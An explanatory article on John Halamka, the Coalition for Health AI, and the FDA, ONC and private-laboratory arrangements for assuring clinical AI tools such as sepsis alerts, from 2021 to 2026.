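# John Halamka on government regulation and private assurance of health AI

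## Who oversees health AI in the United States, and where Halamka stands

John Halamka is an American emergency physician and medical informatics specialist. He is president of Mayo Clinic Platform, the arm of the Mayo Clinic that works on data and algorithms, and he chairs the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a private non-profit that writes voluntary standards for medical AI. Since 2021 he has argued publicly about who should decide whether a medical algorithm is good enough to use on patients: federal agencies, the companies that write the software, the hospitals that run it, or a private body that companies and hospitals set up together.

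American practice mixes all of these, and experts disagree about the mix. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has asked Congress for a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He thinks regulators should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

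Sepsis warning software is a good test case for current oversight of health AI. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill quickly. Software in a hospital's electronic health record can estimate a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results, and alert a nurse or doctor when the risk crosses a threshold. The model can miss cases, leaving patients untreated, or alert so often that staff learn to ignore it. Whether anyone outside the hospital checks for these faults depends on how the vendor designed the tool and how the hospital obtained it.

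### The FDA and the definition of a device

The FDA can regulate software only if it counts as a medical device, a category Congress narrowed in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2024), the Act excluded administrative software, general wellness apps, electronic patient records and programs that only store or display certain data. It also excluded some clinical decision support software, which advises clinicians.

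Decision support software must meet four conditions to avoid regulation as a medical device. It must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's data or a clinical guideline. Its advice must go to a health professional. And the professional must be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that the professional is not meant to "rely primarily" on the software, as the statute puts it (quoted in Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

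A sepsis warning is close to the line between exempt software and a regulated medical device. If it displays a risk score beside the temperature and white-cell count that raised the score, and leaves the next step to the doctor, the vendor has a decent argument that the tool is exempt. That argument is weaker if the tool sounds an alarm calling for immediate treatment, based on a model whose reasoning nobody on the ward can see. The FDA revised its guidance on the subject in January 2026, and according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, software that issues time-critical directives or obscures its logic is likely to face device oversight. The guidance is non-binding, and the developer makes the first judgement about which side of the line its product falls on.

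Under the same revision, the FDA will ease enforcement for some tools that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, a change it made without asking for public comment, the National Law Review reported. Critics of the stricter 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the agency was adding conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington.

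Where the FDA does have authority, its review is limited. Most AI devices are classed as moderate-risk and reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA had authorised about 950 AI-enabled devices by August 2024, most of them in radiology. Makers must report adverse events after a device goes on sale, but clearance before sale cannot establish how a sepsis model will perform on a particular hospital's patients two years later.

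Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, told a CHAI meeting in early 2024 that health AI was "too large to be contained within the FDA", as Wicklund reports in *AI Coalition Pushes Forward with Governance Plans*. Califf was particularly worried about post-deployment monitoring, which means checking how a model performs after a hospital has begun to use it. He said that no American health system could do this systematically except during a hospital admission. Sepsis is one of the easier cases because the outcome often shows up before the patient goes home, whereas a model that predicts cancer five years out is much harder to follow. The FDA is still working out its approach to newer systems. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for views on generative AI in patient care, according to Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*.

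### ONC and the record software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), like the FDA, is part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS renamed it ASTP/ONC in 2024 and restored the old name in October 2026. ONC runs a certification programme for health record software. The programme is voluntary, as ONC stresses in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes, so a large vendor can hardly avoid certification.

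ONC has no authority over a sepsis warning algorithm as a medical product, but it can set conditions for the record system that carries it. Since January 2025, a vendor that supplies a predictive tool as part of certified software has had to disclose specified facts about how it built and tested the tool. The definition of a predictive tool applied regardless of purpose or level of risk, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The disclosure requirement therefore covered gaps in the FDA's authority, including sepsis scores that fell outside the definition of a medical device.

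The disclosure requirement applied only to tools "supplied as part of certified health IT", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so it did not cover models that a hospital's own data scientists wrote. ONC also does not test algorithms, so a vendor could meet the requirement by truthfully disclosing a mediocre sepsis model.

Most of this will soon end. On 26 October 2026 ONC finalised HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven more (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). One revision ends the disclosure duty for predictive tools. It also ends the developer's duties to keep the disclosures current and to manage the tool's risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The change takes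 effect on 28 December 2026.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC justified the proposed removal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC is probably right about clinicians, but some commenters pointed out that the real readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams, and a large majority of commenters opposed the removal. The last reason is weaker, because the FDA cannot take over the oversight of a tool that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device.

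The discrimination rule is the only federal rule that still applies to such a tool. It requires providers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age and similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule would cover a sepsis model that uses age as an input, but because it addresses discrimination rather than overall performance, a model that performed equally badly for everyone could comply.

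### CHAI and its vocabulary

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has no legal power, so it cannot approve a product, fine a vendor or compel a disclosure. A CHAI slide lists Mayo Clinic, Duke Health, Johns Hopkins, Stanford Medicine, the research non-profit MITRE and several University of California institutions as founding members, with Google, Microsoft, Optum and SAS as industry partners. The same slide lists the FDA and ONC as government partners, so the regulators were close to the group early on.

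Accounts of when CHAI was founded differ. The Congressional Research Service gives December 2022. Wicklund gives April 2023, but he may have mistaken the publication of CHAI's first blueprint for trustworthy health AI that month for its founding. Halamka said in May 2026 that he and others put the coalition together "about four years ago", which points to 2022, and the date is sometimes given as 2021. Most likely, an informal collaboration was under way by 2022 and became a formal organisation in stages, since CHAI named its first chief executive and board only in early 2024.

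Halamka explained CHAI's purpose to Chip Kahn, a health policy fellow and podcast host, in KFF's *What AI Can Do* (2026). A doctor commits malpractice by departing from the community standard of care, he said, and a bad outcome alone does not prove it. No such standard existed for judging an algorithm. If enough organisations across government, universities and industry agreed on one, he argued, a hospital could adopt it instead of inventing its own. His reasoning suggests that a voluntary standard might gain some legal weight if courts came to treat it as what a careful hospital does. For now, a vendor can ignore CHAI without penalty. A CHAI standard could cover every version of the sepsis warning, including the homemade one that neither agency sees, but only where the developer or the hospital chooses to follow it.

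CHAI and Halamka use the term *data card* for a short description of the patients and records on which a developer trained a model. Halamka gave Kahn the hypothetical example of an algorithm trained on 10 million Mayo patients in Minnesota, many of them "Scandinavian Lutherans", and then used in rural Georgia. The data card would at least show the Georgia hospital that its patients differ from those in the training data.

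A *model card* is a short report of what a model is for and how well it performs, including in different patient groups. Halamka wants performance broken down by group, and he recalled a case that illustrates why. About 20 years ago, he said, Microsoft took algorithms developed at MedStar in Washington, where patients typically had insurance, to a clinic six blocks away that served mostly people on Medicaid, the public programme for those with low incomes. The algorithms "didn't work at all" there. He gave no figures, so the story is weak evidence. One of the headings on CHAI's slides is "All Models are Local". ONC has used "AI model card" more loosely, for its whole list of required disclosures, including training data.

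Developers write both cards about their own products. An *assurance laboratory* is an organisation outside the developer that tests a health AI model against agreed standards and reports the results. CHAI representatives proposed a national network of these laboratories in December 2023.

The standards themselves need some content, and federal officials supplied five test words: fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, or FAVES. Twenty-eight health care companies pledged in December 2023 to work towards them, and the Congressional Research Service reproduces the definitions in the pledge:

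- **Fair:** the model's outcomes show no prejudice or favouritism towards a person or group because of their characteristics.
- **Appropriate:** the outputs suit the particular setting and population.
- **Valid:** the model estimates its target accurately, on outside data as well as the developer's own.
- **Effective:** the outcomes have shown benefit in real-world conditions.
- **Safe:** there are no known unacceptable risks, and the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks.

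The difference between a valid model and an effective one matters most for sepsis warnings. A model can predict sepsis accurately and still help nobody if its warnings tend to come after the doctor has ordered antibiotics.

### Halamka's roles and interests

Halamka came to AI policy from hospital computing. He was chief information officer at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where, by Kahn's account, he ran IT for more than two decades. He also advised the Bush and Obama administrations on national health IT. He has been president of Mayo Clinic Platform since 2020. He co-founded CHAI and became chair of its first board in 2024.

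He also has a stake in the outcome. Mayo develops algorithms, evaluates its own and other companies' products, and recommends the ones it approves to about 50 affiliated hospitals around the world. Halamka told Kahn that Mayo's chief executive, Gianrico Farrugia, had set him the target of spreading these algorithms across the globe and touching 4 billion lives by 2030. That target gives him a reason to prefer rules that let algorithms spread quickly. He also has a reason to favor CHAI's kind of standard. Every algorithm at Mayo already has a data card and a model card, Halamka said, so a norm calling for both would add little burden for Mayo and more for a small start-up.

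Mayo also has close ties to government. Micky Tripathi, who led ONC under President Biden, is now Mayo's chief AI implementation officer. When Halamka says hospitals like his should do the checking, he is describing work that Mayo already does and wants to do more of. None of this makes him wrong, and an institution that has reviewed hundreds of algorithms would know things that a regulator does not.

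### 140 data elements in 11 minutes

In the same interview, Halamka told Kahn about an experience behind his wariness of government demands. In 2009 the Obama administration was preparing to push American medicine onto electronic records, and Halamka, who says he was then chair of the Healthcare Information Technology Standards Panel, had to ask federal agencies what the records should contain. The FDA wanted to track implants for safety and recalls, so it asked that doctors record every device in a patient's body at every visit. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services wanted data for 40 quality measures. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted early notice of infections entering the community.

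Halamka could not object to any of the requirements. "Are we going to argue against quality?" he asked Kahn. But he said clinicians eventually had to enter 140 data elements in an 11-minute visit, while showing empathy and never committing malpractice. He called this impossible and blamed it for burnout.

Halamka's story criticizes him as much as the agencies, since he collected the requests. His complaint is that each agency asked for something sensible, but nobody had the job of counting the total or turning down a good request. Someone who draws that lesson will ask who has to carry out any new federal requirement and what work they already have, even when the requirement looks harmless on its own.

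The story is a polished anecdote, told 17 years later with round numbers, and it applies only partly to AI. The burden in 2009 fell on doctors and nurses during visits, while a duty to disclose how a sepsis model performs falls mainly on the company that sells it. Halamka also thinks technology has since eased the original problem. He told Kahn that software that listens to the conversation between doctor and patient can now fill in many of the 140 elements, leaving the clinician to correct and sign the result.

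## What Halamka asked of government, 2021 to early 2024

In September 2021, Halamka complained that the FDA asked for too little evidence. In *Reimagining the FDA's Role in Digital Medicine*, he and Paul Cerrato argued that the agency should go beyond checking that software was safe and devote more resources to finding out how well it worked. Cerrato, a research analyst at Mayo Clinic Platform, also co-wrote the later blog posts discussed below.

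They began with two products that had better evidence than most. The first, IDx-DR, screens for eye damage caused by diabetes. The FDA cleared it in 2018 and had looked at prospective studies of it, which enrol patients first and then record what happens to them. Retrospective studies run the model on old records, which is cheaper but gives less evidence of how the tool will work in a clinic. The second, GI Genius, flags polyps during a colonoscopy. In an Italian trial of 685 patients, doctors using this kind of software found significantly more adenomas, the growths that can turn into cancer, with no loss of safety.

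Even the Italian trial did not fully satisfy Halamka and Cerrato, who asked whether results from about 600 Italians would hold for Americans and noted that the trial report did not mention people of colour or poorer patients. The question was fair, but they had no evidence that the software would do worse in the United States. The appearance of polyps on camera probably varies less between countries than the test-ordering habits that affect a sepsis model's data.

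Their broader evidence came from Eric Wu of Stanford University and colleagues, who had examined 130 AI devices cleared by the FDA.

| What Wu's team found | Devices |
| --- | --- |
| Rested on retrospective studies | 126 of 130 |
| Reported no evaluation at more than one site | 93 of 130 |
| Gave no sample size for the test population | 59 of 130 |
| Discussed a demographic subgroup | 17 of 130 |
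| High-risk devices with a prospective trial | 0 of 54 |

Some of these figures measure only what companies reported. A company may have tested its product at five hospitals without reporting it, but a hospital deciding whether to buy can't use a test it doesn't know about. The last row is the most worrying, because the devices that could do the most harm had none of the stronger kind of evidence.

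Halamka and Cerrato wanted "a more thorough approach" from the FDA. They wrote that Mayo and several other academic medical centres were meanwhile considering a standard label for algorithms. It would list the model's name, developer, version, intended use and accuracy, and the characteristics of the data used to train and evaluate it. They hoped to combine this label with a "more robust FDA approval process".

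A product can still be sold if its label discloses that it was never tested in a prospective trial. Only the FDA could make such a trial a condition of sale. Halamka and Cerrato did not say which devices should need one, or whether the agency could require it under the 510(k) process, which mainly requires similarity to an existing product.

### Two federal documents in October 2022

A year later they reviewed two new federal documents in a post that Becker's Hospital Review dates to 7 October. One was a proposed rule against discrimination in health care. The HHS Office for Civil Rights issued it with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), according to the American College of Radiology's *ACR Provides Input for HHS Proposal Regarding Nondiscrimination During AI Use* (2022). Under the proposal, a hospital would not be liable for an algorithm it did not develop, but it could be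 liable for a decision it made by relying on that algorithm. For example, a hospital might be liable if a vendor's sepsis score led its doctors to treat older patients worse.

In *Here's to the Cautious Ones*, Halamka and Cerrato quoted this passage without objection. They took the proposal as practical advice to keep a human in charge, and liked the choice of the term "augmented intelligence" over "artificial intelligence".

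The other document was the FDA's account of which decision support software counts as a medical device. Halamka and Cerrato mistakenly called it a "proposed rule", which is a draft of binding law open to public comment. It was final, nonbinding guidance, and McCarty (2023), in *ONC proposal would add to regulatory burden for CDS software*, describes it as final guidance. Halamka and Cerrato's offer of CHAI's help "as the policy process evolves" therefore made sense for the discrimination rule but came late for the guidance.

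They got most of the substance right. They listed the four conditions for exemption and noted that apps giving a risk score for a disease would be regulated. Unlike other critics of the 2022 guidance, they did not complain that this was too strict, and they ended by praising a "delicate balance between crazy and cautious".

### The soup label

By 2023 Halamka was describing a narrower job for government. In *Generative AI holds enormous promise for health care*, an interview for the consulting firm Deloitte, Doty and Bhatt asked him what part government should play in regulating AI. He said that a shopper who reads that a can of soup contains 1,000 milligrams of sodium may put it back, but the buyer of an AI model has no such label. He suggested that a data card could fill the gap, and said that "government should set the standards so that private industry can run the metrics".

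Halamka repeated the idea late that year on the Chilcast, a podcast from the analyst firm Chilmark Research. He said government was good at working out what to measure and should then turn the measuring over to industry. He cited as a precedent the federal push for electronic records, when the government set the measurement standards and a vendor could choose among several laboratories. He admitted that this was "not the best metaphor".

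He also explained how a label might address bias. In his example, a cardiology algorithm works poorly for patients with a body mass index above 35 but has an AUC of 0.92 for those below 31, meaning it ranks a patient with the condition above one without it about 92% of the time. Halamka would keep the algorithm and add a large warning that it is only for patients below 31. Suchi Saria, a co-founder of CHAI who runs the medical AI company Bayesian Health, compared this with drug labels, which name the patients a drug is meant for.

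Jody Ranck, the moderator, asked whether some groups would end up with no algorithm. A warning label protects heavier patients from a bad prediction, but they still have no tool that works for them. Saria thought insurers and government programmes might have to pay for tools that serve neglected groups, which goes well beyond disclosure.

The soup comparison works best for a model that makes one kind of prediction. Halamka told Deloitte about a test in which testers gave a chatbot the case of a 59-year-old with chest pain, low blood pressure and pain in the left leg. Asked for a diagnosis, it answered heart attack. The patient had a tear in the aorta, and Halamka said that following the chatbot's instructions would probably have been fatal. When the testers asked instead for the one condition they shouldn't miss, the chatbot named the tear. Because the question determined whether the answer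 was dangerous or useful, it is hard to see what accuracy figure should go on the chatbot's label. Halamka conceded that generative AI is much harder to measure than predictive AI.

On both occasions he also gave the E in FAVES as "equitable", where the federal word is "effective". This was probably a slip, but his version of the test leaves out whether the software helps patients, a question he and Cerrato had pressed on the FDA in 2021.

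### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023. Halamka had helped prepare it, and said on the Chilcast that he and Saria had attended White House meetings every other Friday that autumn. He called the process "extraordinarily inclusive" and was pleased that the order set out what should happen in health care and left open how to do it. He also said its call for public-private oversight described the sort of work CHAI does, although the order did not name the coalition, so he had something to gain from the order he was praising.

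Halamka and Cerrato responded to the order in November 2023 in *AI Regulations Require a Nuanced Approach*. They listed the order's main demands, including that developers of the most powerful systems share safety test results with the government, and noted its instruction to HHS to collect reports of unsafe AI practices and act on them. They concluded that the order and the European Union's AI Act might not meet every challenge but were "an important step in the right direction".

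That supports regulation in general and commits them to little. The European bans they listed, such as those on facial recognition in public places and social scoring, have almost nothing to do with clinical algorithms. They also described European regulations as "enacted", although they said the final details of the AI Act were still under debate.

The order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, ten days after HHS published the strategic plan for AI that the order had called for, the Congressional Research Service reports. He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order. A federal request for comments in February 2025 said that the order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI".

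### HTI-1 and the 31 attributes

ONC's disclosure rule, HTI-1, remained in effect after the revocation. ONC had proposed it in April 2023, six months before Biden signed the order, and Congress gave the office its power to certify record software. HHS announced the final version in December 2023, ONC (2024) published it on 9 January, and it took effect on 11 March, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* page.

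In *Responsible AI Requires a Delicate Balancing Act*, Halamka and Cerrato welcomed the rule. The post is undated, but they wrote that ONC had "recently" issued the final version, so it probably dates from December 2023 or early 2024. They repeated their 2021 concerns about small data sets, neglected groups and heavy reliance on retrospective studies, and presented the rule as a response to those concerns.

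HTI-1 gave vendors a list of 31 facts, called source attributes, to make available to users of a predictive tool. As Nonalgorithmic summarises them, they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients, with its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- the plan for maintaining and monitoring it

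A hospital could look up whether the developer of a sepsis warning model had tested it outside the hospital where it was built. This would fix some of the reporting gaps that Wu's team had counted, but only for tools supplied with certified record software.

ONC, which certifies record systems, did not plan to test or approve the tools itself. According to Halamka and Cerrato, the rule was meant to give others enough information to judge whether a product met the FAVES tests. That fits the role Halamka had given government in the Deloitte interview. He and Cerrato did not object to the burden of 31 items, which fell on vendors, not clinicians.

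The AI disclosure requirement stays in force until HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC first proposed to drop 34 certification criteria, as Covington reported in January, but the final rule drops 14. ONC gave way on many other points but kept its plan to remove the AI disclosures. One reason for the proposal was that nobody had shown the disclosures to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the vendors, said it was pleased with several of the changes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reported opponents' warning that repeal would remove the only federal transparency mandate for clinical AI inside certified records.

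### Can every buyer use a label?

Most shoppers know that a lot of salt is bad for them, but far fewer hospital managers can tell whether an AUC of 0.92 in another provider's patients is a reason to buy an AI tool. Many smaller providers lack the data scientists that a large academic hospital can ask. NACHC (2026), the association of community health centres, told ONC that its members often depend on outside vendors and lack their own technical staff.

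Halamka knew about this problem. He said on the Chilcast that Mayo gives its 73 affiliated community hospitals a "starter pack" of algorithms, and he told Deloitte that such hospitals may lack the staff to deploy AI alone. The pack is sensible help, but a hospital that accepts it is relying on Mayo's judgement and hardly needs the label, and a clinic with no such partner gets little from either the pack or the label.

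Labels can still help people who never read them if someone competent does. The California Attorney General (2026) urged ONC to keep the disclosures, partly because transparency helps officials enforce the law, and warned that repeal would place a significant burden on providers. After 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract. A rural clinic probably can't insist on that the way a big hospital chain can.

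A label tells even a careful reader only what the developer knew when writing it. Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatment requests is a useful comparison. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure was 84% after clinicians had reviewed them. The public learned this from government records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. A label written before launch could usefully have disclosed that the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials, but not how often clinicians would overrule the software. Learning that requires measuring the tool in use, so Halamka's plan depends heavily on the private measurement that he wanted to follow the federal standard.

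### Who writes the standard?

Halamka described government's role differently in different settings. In 2021 he and Cerrato expected academic medical centres to design the label. In 2023 he told Deloitte that government should set the standards, a few months after CHAI published its own 24-page blueprint for trustworthy AI. These positions are compatible if government names the topics and a coalition fills in the details, which is roughly how he read Biden's executive order.

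But if a federal rule required a vendor to report how well its sepsis model performs, someone would have to choose how early an alert must come to count as correct and how many false alarms are acceptable. Lenient criteria can make a mediocre model look good. Coalition members that sell or distribute algorithms, as Mayo does, have an interest in how lenient the criteria are.

Halamka expected several organisations to test health AI. On the Chilcast he guessed that Mayo, Duke and Stanford would each run a laboratory, and said that Saria's company could run one too, although it builds the kind of product such a laboratory would test. Ranck pointed out that several bodies were already working on their own certifications. Saria feared a list of 200 metrics that developers would tick off without improving anything.

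Halamka was less worried, because "we'll all follow the same rubric". He was counting on federal rules, including HTI-1, to supply that rubric. Private groups can write their own rubrics, and RSNA, the radiologists' society, already has a format for model cards and a website where developers can publish them. But the private formats are voluntary, and HTI-5 removes the federal one.

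## The plan for assurance laboratories and its collapse, 2023 to 2025

By the end of 2023 ONC had settled what vendors must disclose about their algorithms, but nobody was responsible for checking those disclosures. That December the medical journal JAMA published a plan to fill this gap. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) called for a public-private partnership to support a network of assurance laboratories whose reports could be widely shared. Nigam Shah, the lead author, is chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care. His eight co-authors included Halamka, Saria and Brian Anderson, who became CHAI's chief executive three months later. Two other co-authors were federal officials at the time. Micky Tripathi headed ONC, and Troy Tazbaz ran the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence.

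### What a laboratory would do

The authors thought medicine had plenty of advice on evaluating AI but no national system for applying it. Earlier research had found more than 200 recommendations for reporting a model's performance or describing its data, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Published trials each used their own criteria, so it was hard for a hospital to compare two products. The authors were especially concerned about unregulated software, such as models for billing, scheduling and early detection of disease. The laboratories they proposed could test a sepsis model whether it came from the record vendor, another company or the hospital's own staff.

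In a blog post in January 2024, Halamka and Cerrato, in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, listed five jobs for the network:

- measure a model's technical performance and look for bias
- assess how it performs in subgroups of patients
- evaluate its usability in prospective studies
- simulate, before deployment, what would happen if a hospital acted on its output
- monitor it once it is in use

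The simulation is the least familiar of these. Suppose a sepsis model would send 30 alerts a shift to a ward whose nurses can respond to ten. A laboratory could use old records to estimate how many septic patients the nurses would reach in time, which a hospital would want to know before buying the model.

Anderson told an audience at the National Institutes of Health in March 2024 that CHAI would publish the results as report cards in a registry "for everyone to see", according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. He compared the plan to Consumer Reports and expected about 30 laboratories that year.

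The JAMA paper also considered local laboratories, national ones run by the government, commercial ones, and helping developers to test at each site. It proposed starting with a small number of laboratories that would try different approaches. Halamka and Cerrato objected to two of the alternatives. They wrote that if every provider built its own laboratory, smaller hospital systems would lose out because they lack the resources of a big academic centre, and that laboratories run by large AI developers were "not an ideal situation for ethical reasons".

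The first reason is convincing, since a rural hospital that cannot interpret a model card is unlikely to run a testing programme. The second is right too, but it also applies to Mayo. Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* quotes Halamka at a health IT conference that March: "Mayo has an assurance lab, and we test commercial algorithms and self-developed algorithms." An academic hospital has duties to patients that a software company lacks, but it also has an interest in how its own products compare with others'.

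### The case for private testing

Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, supported the plan partly because his agency lacked the staff to police AI adequately, Reader (2024) reported for Politico. Califf later said the FDA could not monitor all advanced AI tools without doubling its staff, according to *The government can't ensure artificial intelligence is safe* (2025), and Congress was unlikely to pay for that. Anderson argued for speed because he feared that drafting and balloting formal standards would take so long that the technology would outpace them.

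Califf's point shows that the FDA needed help, but not that the help should come from organisations with their own algorithms. The better argument for the laboratories is that a larger FDA would still have no authority over a sepsis score that Congress has exempted from device regulation. Hospitals also hold the patient records that a tester needs. Anderson wanted data from places as different as inner-city Chicago, rural Kansas and the Navajo Nation, and a network of hospitals could probably assemble it more easily than a federal reviewer.

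### Objections and replies

Start-ups and their investors objected within days of CHAI's launch as a non-profit in March 2024. CHAI had promised laboratories by the end of the summer, and Halamka expected major universities to host most of them. Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said that several of the proposed reviewers ran AI incubators, whose products might compete with those under review. Punit Soni, who runs the start-up Suki AI, warned of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the regulator or rules meant to restrain them.

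Halamka replied that CHAI would charge dues on a sliding scale, to give firms equitable access to the laboratories. Anderson said that smaller firms that wanted to influence the standards should join, and that 1,800 organisations already had. Annual fees ranged from $5,000 for small companies to $250,000 for large ones.

These replies deal with cost and with having a say, but Yoo was objecting to a conflict of interest. A start-up could pay its $5,000, attend every meeting and still have to hand its sepsis model to a hospital that was building a competing one. Michael Pencina, a co-founder of CHAI and another of the JAMA authors, told Fierce Healthcare that large technology companies had only one of the seven votes on CHAI's board. That reasonably answers the concern that Google and Microsoft ran the coalition, but not Yoo's complaint about the hospitals that would host the laboratories.

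Anderson came closer to answering Yoo's objection at the end of 2024, when he said the final rules might go beyond disclosure and bar a laboratory from evaluating a model where it had "a commercial opportunity to benefit". A firm rule like that would have met the objection, but it would also have restricted Mayo Clinic Platform, one of seven organisations CHAI was then certifying as laboratories. The certification framework CHAI used in 2025 relied on conflict-of-interest disclosures and agreements.

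Shamim Nemati, a professor of medicine at the University of California San Diego, objected on scientific grounds. He preferred conventional validation, such as government-regulated multi-site clinical trials, and wanted AI tested well beyond the large academic centres. A team led by his university colleague John Ayers had just complained in JAMA that no universal, external approval process assessed whether AI products benefit patients, as Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2024) reported. Anderson answered that the laboratories would test models on retrospective data, which costs less than a multi-site trial. He said small rural health systems could also become laboratories, and that CHAI would offer its members toolkits for adjusting models to their own patients.

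Anderson was right about the cost, but old records can't show whether doctors would have acted on a sepsis model's alerts or whether more patients would have survived. In 2021 Halamka and Cerrato had criticised the FDA for clearing devices on retrospective evidence, and in January 2024 they still listed prospective studies among the network's tasks. The laboratories Anderson described two months later were open to the criticism Halamka had made of the FDA. A sensible compromise would have been to screen every model on old records and require trials of the riskiest, but neither man seems to have proposed this in these exchanges.

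House Republicans were more concerned about the government's role. At a hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa asked whether the FDA would outsource certification to CHAI, and said the arrangement did not "pass the smell test". On 18 June she and three colleagues wrote to the FDA, warning it not to outsource its responsibilities to organisations that did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance. In a second letter that autumn, they told Tripathi they were troubled by the idea of fee-based laboratories made up of competing companies.

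Pencina called the claim about small businesses false and said CHAI had hundreds of start-ups as members. The FDA said that it routinely worked with industry groups and listed six such digital health partnerships on its website. CHAI had the stronger reply that much of the software in question was outside the FDA's authority, so the agency had nothing to outsource. But the JAMA paper had suggested that the laboratories could also offer "services supporting federal regulation", and two of its authors were federal officials who then joined CHAI's board as non-voting members. The lawmakers therefore had good reason to ask about the line between advice and regulation.

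The Paragon Health Institute, a conservative think tank with close ties to President Trump's advisers, wanted the FDA to lead. Kev Coleman argued in *Healthcare AI Regulation* (2024) that new rules could not make up for the agency's shortage of staff and expertise. He also distrusted private oversight, since many of the institutions qualified to evaluate medical AI develop it themselves. His plan would avoid this conflict of interest, but it depends on money that Califf doubted Congress would provide. Coleman also considered the FDA's existing software categories adequate, so the exempt sepsis score would still have no outside reviewer under his plan.

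By September 2025 Coleman and Pencina were writing together. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) proposed that the FDA remain responsible for reviewing devices before sale, and that new effort focus on unpredictable AI devices that could seriously harm patients. Some devices would periodically repeat the tests they had passed before approval. For others, hospitals would pool data on errors and safety events in a shared registry. The FDA would set broad goals, and coalitions of hospitals, manufacturers and technology companies would run the system day to day. This division of labour is close to the one Halamka described in 2023, but the proposal covers only software that counts as a medical device.

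### From laboratories to governance

Tripathi and Tazbaz left CHAI's board in July 2024, about three weeks after the Republicans' letter to the FDA. Tripathi said that his new post as chief AI officer of HHS could create conflicts, and that his departure did not reflect on CHAI. The FDA said it no longer needed to engage with the group at board level. CHAI (2024) told members that ONC still supported its work. Tripathi's explanation is plausible, because he had taken on a wider job, but the timing suggests that the letter played some part.

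HHS still backed the idea, and in September its deputy secretary, Andrea Palm, announced that the administration would launch a national network of assurance laboratories. Anderson said he didn't know what the announcement meant, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, the fullest account of the plan's collapse.

A month later, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss how the laboratories would work. They were still asking who the customers would be, who would pay for the tests and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Some doubted that a single certification could protect patients when hospitals differ and models deteriorate. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

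The laboratories came closest to having regulatory backing in January 2025, when HHS published its strategic plan for AI in the last days of the Biden administration. The plan anticipated "a public/private approach to quality assurance", cited the JAMA article and said the department might consider rules to motivate and support validation.

Anderson dates the collapse to about the start of President Trump's second term. He recalled that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which he would not name, told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to oversee many more. After similar conversations with other providers, CHAI turned from testing before purchase to governance, which means keeping track of the AI a hospital already uses, including whether its performance drifts or it fails particular groups.

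CHAI did not announce the change for months. In late May 2025 it certified its first testing partnership, which looked much like an assurance laboratory. Mount Sinai's medical school in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta supplied patient data, and the company BeeKeeperAI offered a secure environment where developers could test their heart failure models on the data.

Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* shows how far the plan had shrunk. The vendor would decide whether to publish its results, so a company could withhold a bad score. The partnership could not test a model on a buyer's own patients. Mount Sinai had invested in BeeKeeperAI, though this is a milder conflict of interest than owning a rival product. No models were being tested or waiting to be tested. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, explained that many start-ups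 were not ready, and that another validation "could create waves" for those already selling.

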